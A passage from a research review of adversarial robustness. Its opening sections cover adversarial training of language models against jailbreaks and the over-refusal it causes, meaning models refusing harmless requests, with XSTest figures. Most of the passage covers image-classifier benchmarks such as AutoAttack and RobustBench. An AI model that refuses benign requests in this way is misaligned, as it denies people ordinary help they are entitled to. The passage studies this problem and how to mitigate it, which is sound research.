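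*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which builds on CAT and CAPO and gives more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest loss, as tail-risk training does with random perturbations.

Neither the CAT nor the LAT experiments included training on random embedding noise of the same size, which is the natural average-case control. The linear approximation suggests that such training would do little, because a random perturbation of an embedding of 4,096 numbers typically has only 1/64 of its length along the gradient. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) uses random embedding noise as a defence, but adds it when the model answers a prompt, not during training. It combines the model's predictions from several noisy copies of the prompt, so the noise can disrupt an attack even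 if the model hasn't learned to resist it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* recommends training on perturbed copies of the text, which takes little compute, to protect against natural variations in input.

### Over-refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a request that sounds harmful but is benign. Adversarial training encourages over-refusal because a model that refuses everything also resists every jailbreak. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the model's internal representations, which do not separate malicious requests well enough from harmless ones that resemble them.

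The original tests of CAT and LAT mostly missed how often the models refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful training data. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. Most CAT models answered at least 95%, but the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini answered 65%. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of benign requests. But on XSTest, whose requests look more dangerous, the released CAT version of Zephyr-7B answered 50.8% and the released LAT version of Llama-3 answered 63.6%.

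The size of the loss depends on the test procedure. *MixAT* found that CAT lowered the XSTest score of Llama-3-8B from 98% to 48%, while Hu and colleagues measured a fall from 66% to 46%. The two studies nearly agree on the trained model but differ by 32 points on the original one, so they probably prompted the models or scored their answers differently.

More robust models have usually refused more prompts. In the main results of *MixAT*, every model with an any-attack rate below 50% answered at most 74% of XSTest, while the undefended models all answered at least 98%. DAT answered 46% on both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. CAT also answered 46% on Llama-3, where it was far less robust than DAT, but it answered 54% on Qwen.

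Developers can adjust this balance after training. CAT and MixAT store their changes in small add-on matrices, which MixAT's developers scaled by factors from 0 to 1.5. Factors from 0.5 to 1 gave MixAT good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 made the models refuse many more harmless requests. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) instead adds a separate calibration step after latent training. In its analysis, adversarial training moved the representations of jailbreak prompts away from those of harmless requests and kept harmful and harmless requests apart, a separation that over-refusing models lack.

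## Which robustness gains hold across attacks and benchmarks

Defences for language models often held against one kind of attack and failed against another. Researchers have tested image classifiers for longer and more thoroughly. A reported gain in robust accuracy should survive four changes to the test:

- a stronger attack within the same radius
- a comparison that gives every method the same network, data and training schedule
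- a different dataset
- a kind of perturbation that the network did not meet in training

### Published figures under AutoAttack

The table shows the robust accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 defences when Croce and Hein attacked them with AutoAttack. The published column shows the robust accuracy they used for comparison. All values are percentages, at a radius of 8/255 or very close to it.

| Defence | Clean | Published | AutoAttack |
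|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.4 | 53.1 |
| Local linearisation | 86.3 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| PGD-style training with extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7 | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| Random-start FGSM | 83.3 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Free adversarial training | 86.1 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 60.6 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3 | 68.7 | 36.5 |
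| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.2 | 32.3 | 0.3 |

The first six lost at most five points in the re-evaluation, and the gaps between them barely changed. TRADES led PGD training by 9.4 points beforehand and 9.0 afterward. The lead from extra photographs stayed at 15.5 points. Adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training had the two highest published figures in the table, but both scored well below plain PGD training when re-evaluated.

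Results from AutoAttack's individual attacks show how the original tests went wrong. The adversarial-interpolation network had 71.4% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 37.5% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. The PGD-trained network had 44.8% and 44.3% under the same two attacks. A wide gap in accuracy between two reasonable attacks is therefore a warning sign, regardless of the final score.

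Even the results for defences that held up need careful interpretation. *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), cites Li and colleagues' finding that TRADES itself masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weight. It also describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Attacks designed for one defence

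Developers can overfit their defenses to a fixed set of attacks, even unintentionally. RobustBench therefore invites outside researchers to attack its entries with methods adapted to each one, and lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

MeanSparse shows why both figures matter. It modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small deviations of the internal features from their mean. This hampers ordinary gradient attacks, but an adapted attack gets around it by using a smooth approximation of the operation to compute the gradient. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for three networks on the RobustBench leaderboards.

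| Dataset and base network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

(WRN stands for wide residual network. The first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width relative to a basic design. RaWRN is a modified version.)

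In each case, MeanSparse seemed to add one to two points, but the adapted attack erased the gain. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 because it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. A defence built on neural differential equations fell further, from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the attacker added examples made on its base network. The base network alone scores 66.56%.

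Randomised defences are even harder to test, because the gradient changes from one run to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point before taking a step. In all nine of their tests on randomised defences, accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and in seven the drop exceeded ten points. One model's accuracy fell from a published 47.6% to 9.9%.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports the highest recent figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a randomised network that had no adversarial training. The test used a version of AutoAttack that also averages 20 gradients. The best comparable randomised defence in the paper scored 71.29%. Talluri recounts that an earlier family of randomised defences, which clean up each image with a diffusion model before classifying it, collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled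 enough random draws. The new result should be tested with the same kind of attack before anyone ranks it above deterministic networks.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

A method can also look better than it is because its developers stopped training at a better moment. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran PGD training to the end on four datasets and tracked accuracy under a PGD attack. The table below compares the best accuracy during training with the average over the last five epochs, in per cent.

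| Dataset | ℓ∞ best | ℓ∞ final | ℓ2 best | ℓ2 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0 | 54.4 | 74.8 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 43.2 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 37.0 | 5.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves, but the models still overfitted and had lower peaks.

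Early stopping was enough to close the gap between PGD training and TRADES. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper, the best PGD checkpoint reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. TRADES had also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

The tie also holds under AutoAttack, where Rice and colleagues' published network scores 53.4% and the TRADES network 53.1%. The first network is twice as wide, though, so TRADES may still have a small advantage at equal size.

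Both groups chose their checkpoint by its test accuracy, which normally inflates the reported result. But when Rice and colleagues instead chose it using 1,000 held-out training images, an 18-layer network scored only 0.2 points lower.

Weight penalties and two kinds of image augmentation, cutout and mixup, reduced robust overfitting but did not beat early stopping, which gave 53.1%. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, ended at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 50.9%. Only extra data clearly did better than early stopping alone. Adding 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, and stopping early, gave 59.8%.

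More recent methods have not done much better than PGD training on small networks either. *Robust Alignment* (2026) tested 11 methods on an 18-layer network. Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method that perturbs the weights as well as the images, scored 50.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and SOVR, from 2023, scored 49.4%. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% on a similar network in the FastAT Benchmark.

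### The RobustBench record on CIFAR-10

Over the same years, the best score on the leaderboard rose by almost 30 points, from 44.04% for PGD training to 73.71% for the current leader, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first, and Bunzel's count of 98 CIFAR-10 entries in July 2026 includes nothing published after 2024.

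Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, ran enough controlled experiments to attribute most of that rise to separate causes. They used TRADES throughout and added images generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. The table follows one path from the first entry to the present leader.

| Change | AutoAttack after the change, % | Gain, points |
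|---|---|---|
| PGD training, WRN-34-10 | 44.04 | – |
| TRADES with early stopping and weight averaging, WRN-28-10 | 54.37 | 10.3 |
| 50 million generated images | 64.53 | 10.2 |
| Four times as many epochs, larger batches | 67.17 | 2.6 |
| Larger network, WRN-70-16, and slightly longer training | 70.69 | 3.5 |
| 300 million generated images, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 3.0 |

Most of the 10.3-point gain in the second row depends on the choice of checkpoint rather than on better training methods. The same run scored 45.29% at its last epoch, only slightly more than the original PGD network.

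The size of each gain also depends on the order of the changes. A larger network helps little without more data. In a 2020 study on the leaderboard, going from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 with only the original training images raised robust accuracy from 56.82% to 57.14%. Adding extra real photographs then raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy to 65.87%. Longer training can even hurt without extra data. Wang and colleagues lost 1.4 points when they doubled the number of epochs on the original images, but gained 2.0 points when they did so with 20 million generated images.

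Comparing leaderboard entries that share an architecture and use no extra images better isolates the effect of the training method. On WRN-34-10, TRADES scored 53.08% in 2019, adversarial weight perturbation scored 56.17% in 2020, and the best method on the leaderboard scored 58.04% in 2022. A loss function from 2024 reached 57.09%. The methods therefore improved by about five points after TRADES and then stalled.

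Part of that improvement disappears when data is plentiful. The 2024 loss function beats TRADES by four points on WRN-34-10 with no extra images, but on WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images, it scores 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' version of TRADES. Differences of this size are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five training runs of one setting, but with 10,000 test images, the sampling error on a score near 70% is almost half a point.

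### How generated images help

Wang and colleagues replaced part of each batch with generated images but kept the number of images per epoch the same, so the gain doesn't come from more computation per epoch. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint, % | Last epoch, % |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 50,000 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
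| 200,000 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| 1 million | 63.4 | 63.5 |
| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Robust overfitting had disappeared by one million images. Increasing that to 50 million added only 1.2 points, probably because the network was too small, or the run too short, to benefit from the extra images.

Image quality also affects robust accuracy. It is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images' features in a standard network; lower is better. Images made in 5 generation steps had an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.8% robust accuracy, still more than three points higher than with no extra images. Images made in 20 steps had an FID of 1.8 and gave 63.4%.

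Other ways of adding variety to the training data stopped helping once it included generated images. Wang and colleagues tried cutout, RandAugment and three other schemes, including one designed for adversarial training, and none beat ordinary cropping and flipping.

Data of this kind also improves clean accuracy, which most changes to the loss function do not. TRADES scored about two points lower in clean accuracy than the original PGD network, while the current leader scores 93.7%, six and a half points higher than the PGD network. Even so, when Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

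### Scaling laws and the human limit

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as network size and amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They found that robust accuracy rises with scale but levels off near 90%, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). Better generated images make training more compute-efficient, and poor ones limit the gains from scale.

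Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself, which includes invalid adversarial images that fool people too. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a change of 8/255 at every pixel value can evidently make an ambiguous bird look like a plane. A network that keeps the original label on such an image is hardly more correct than one that doesn't, so 100% is the wrong target at this radius. Even so, current networks are still some 16 points below the predicted plateau.

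Two entries from Bartoldson and colleagues, which both used 300 million generated images, give a rough idea of how much model size helps at the top of the leaderboard. The WRN-82-8 scores 71.59%, and the WRN-94-16, which is twice as wide, scores 73.71%.

### Do generated images resemble the test images too closely?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) raised an objection to these scores in *Rethinking RobustBench*. If a developer generates enough images, some will closely resemble test images, and the network then has an information advantage that has nothing to do with its training method. Pan and Yao argue that with hundreds of millions of images the boundary between training and test data becomes blurred, and that this can bias robustness scores upwards. It is one of their reasons for banning generated data. (Pan is an author of both papers.)

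On CIFAR-10, there is evidence against the objection that the gains come from generated images that nearly copy test images. Wang and colleagues used a generator trained without external datasets, so it had no direct access to the test images. Any resemblance must come from what the training and test images have in common, and using that is ordinary generalisation. A fiftyfold increase in generated images also added only 1.2 points when training length was fixed, which fits poorly with the objection because near-copies should become more common as the collection grows.

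Images closer to the real distribution, as measured by FID, gave better robustness. This result is consistent with the images being better training data and with their revealing something about the test set, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The objection is stronger for the Tiny ImageNet experiments. A generator that Wang and colleagues trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while one trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator brought in much outside data and may have learned from some of the test images.

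One could check this directly by removing the generated images nearest to each test image, retraining, and measuring how far the score falls. Testing the same networks on newly collected photographs would be better still. Even a large bias would mostly affect comparisons between networks trained with and without generated data, because two methods trained on the same generated images would share most of the advantage.

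### Other datasets

Generated images also improve robustness on other datasets, but by varying amounts. On SVHN, 50 million generated images raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 56.8% to 64.0%, and one million from an older generator had already given 61.1%. On CIFAR-100, better images and longer training raised the same architecture's accuracy from 32.1% to 38.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain without outside data was only 1.8 points. This suggests that the method works less well when the generator has to learn 200 classes from a modest dataset, though the short training runs may also have limited the gain.

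On ImageNet at 4/255, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019. The 30 networks in Bunzel's survey average 46.7%. Architecture accounts for more of the progress here than on CIFAR-10. Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme that works for several modern convolutional networks and vision transformers. The clean accuracy of one of their networks, a ConvNeXt-B, is within about a percentage point of the median for ordinary networks trained without extra data, the smallest such gap in Bunzel's ImageNet results.

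Vision transformers did poorly on small datasets until researchers trained them on generated images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers with ten-step TRADES on the generated images from Wang and colleagues. Their best network reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, above the leaderboard's top entry, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100.

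| Network | Epochs | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.8 | 72.2 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.9 | 72.5 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.8 | 75.0 |

With equally long training, the smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, leads by only 0.6 points, but it has a third of the parameters and needs little more than half the computation per image. Training five times as long helps more than changing the architecture. Wu and colleagues used a different optimiser from Wang and colleagues, so they also tested their optimiser on a WRN-28-10, where it made almost no difference (67.4% against 67.3%).

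The transformers depend heavily on generated data. ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% under PGD-40 when trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images. It scored 73.8% with the best mixture, in which nine tenths of the training images were generated, and nearly the same, 73.6%, when all of them were.

### Other norms and radii

All the CIFAR-10 scores above are for one norm and one radius. A network that resists every change within 8/255 also resists every change within a smaller radius, but it may not resist larger ones. Croce and Hein attacked the same randomised classifier at two radii, and its accuracy was 48.0% at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255.

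Robustness within a ball in one norm guarantees little robustness in another. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker at radius 0.5 could change a single pixel value by half its range. In the other direction, the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of about 2.3/255. Any robustness beyond these limits has to come from the network generalising, so researchers have to measure it.

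Architecture can affect how well robustness generalises to unseen attacks. Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet networks only against ℓ∞ attacks and tested them against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Networks were more robust to these attacks when they began with a few convolutional layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches. This is encouraging because the change doesn't require a different training attack.

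MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues (2023), is a much harder test, covering 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Talluri reports that robustness averaged over attacks improved from model to model, but every model did worse than random guessing under the worst choice of attack. This comparison is harsh if the worst case also covers all the strengths, because the score then depends only on the most damaging attack at its strongest setting. In Talluri's own tests across several norms, leading CIFAR-10 models' average robustness was 23.5 points higher than their worst-case robustness.

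### Visible changes and the scale of ordinary training data

Zimmerli and colleagues studied visible image changes that need no access to the model: random perturbations, two kinds of overlaid geometric mask, pasted-in objects, common corruptions, and artistic renditions. They tested 36 ImageNet classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct predictions that a change makes wrong.

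Averaged over the six categories, the success rate followed

55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

The formula predicts an error rate of 36% with 1.2 million images and 23% with 22 billion, a reduction of roughly a third for about 18,000 times as much data. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. The larger models usually had larger training sets, so these figures don't separate the effect of model size from that of data.

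Data quality seems to matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection and had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web performed almost as well.

These models had ordinary training, so the study doesn't show whether adversarial training within a small radius would protect against visible changes. In a related experiment in the same study, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on images with geometric masks over half of them. The networks then handled masks of a different shape but not masks in unfamiliar colours. Six people who sorted masked pictures into ten classes were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty.
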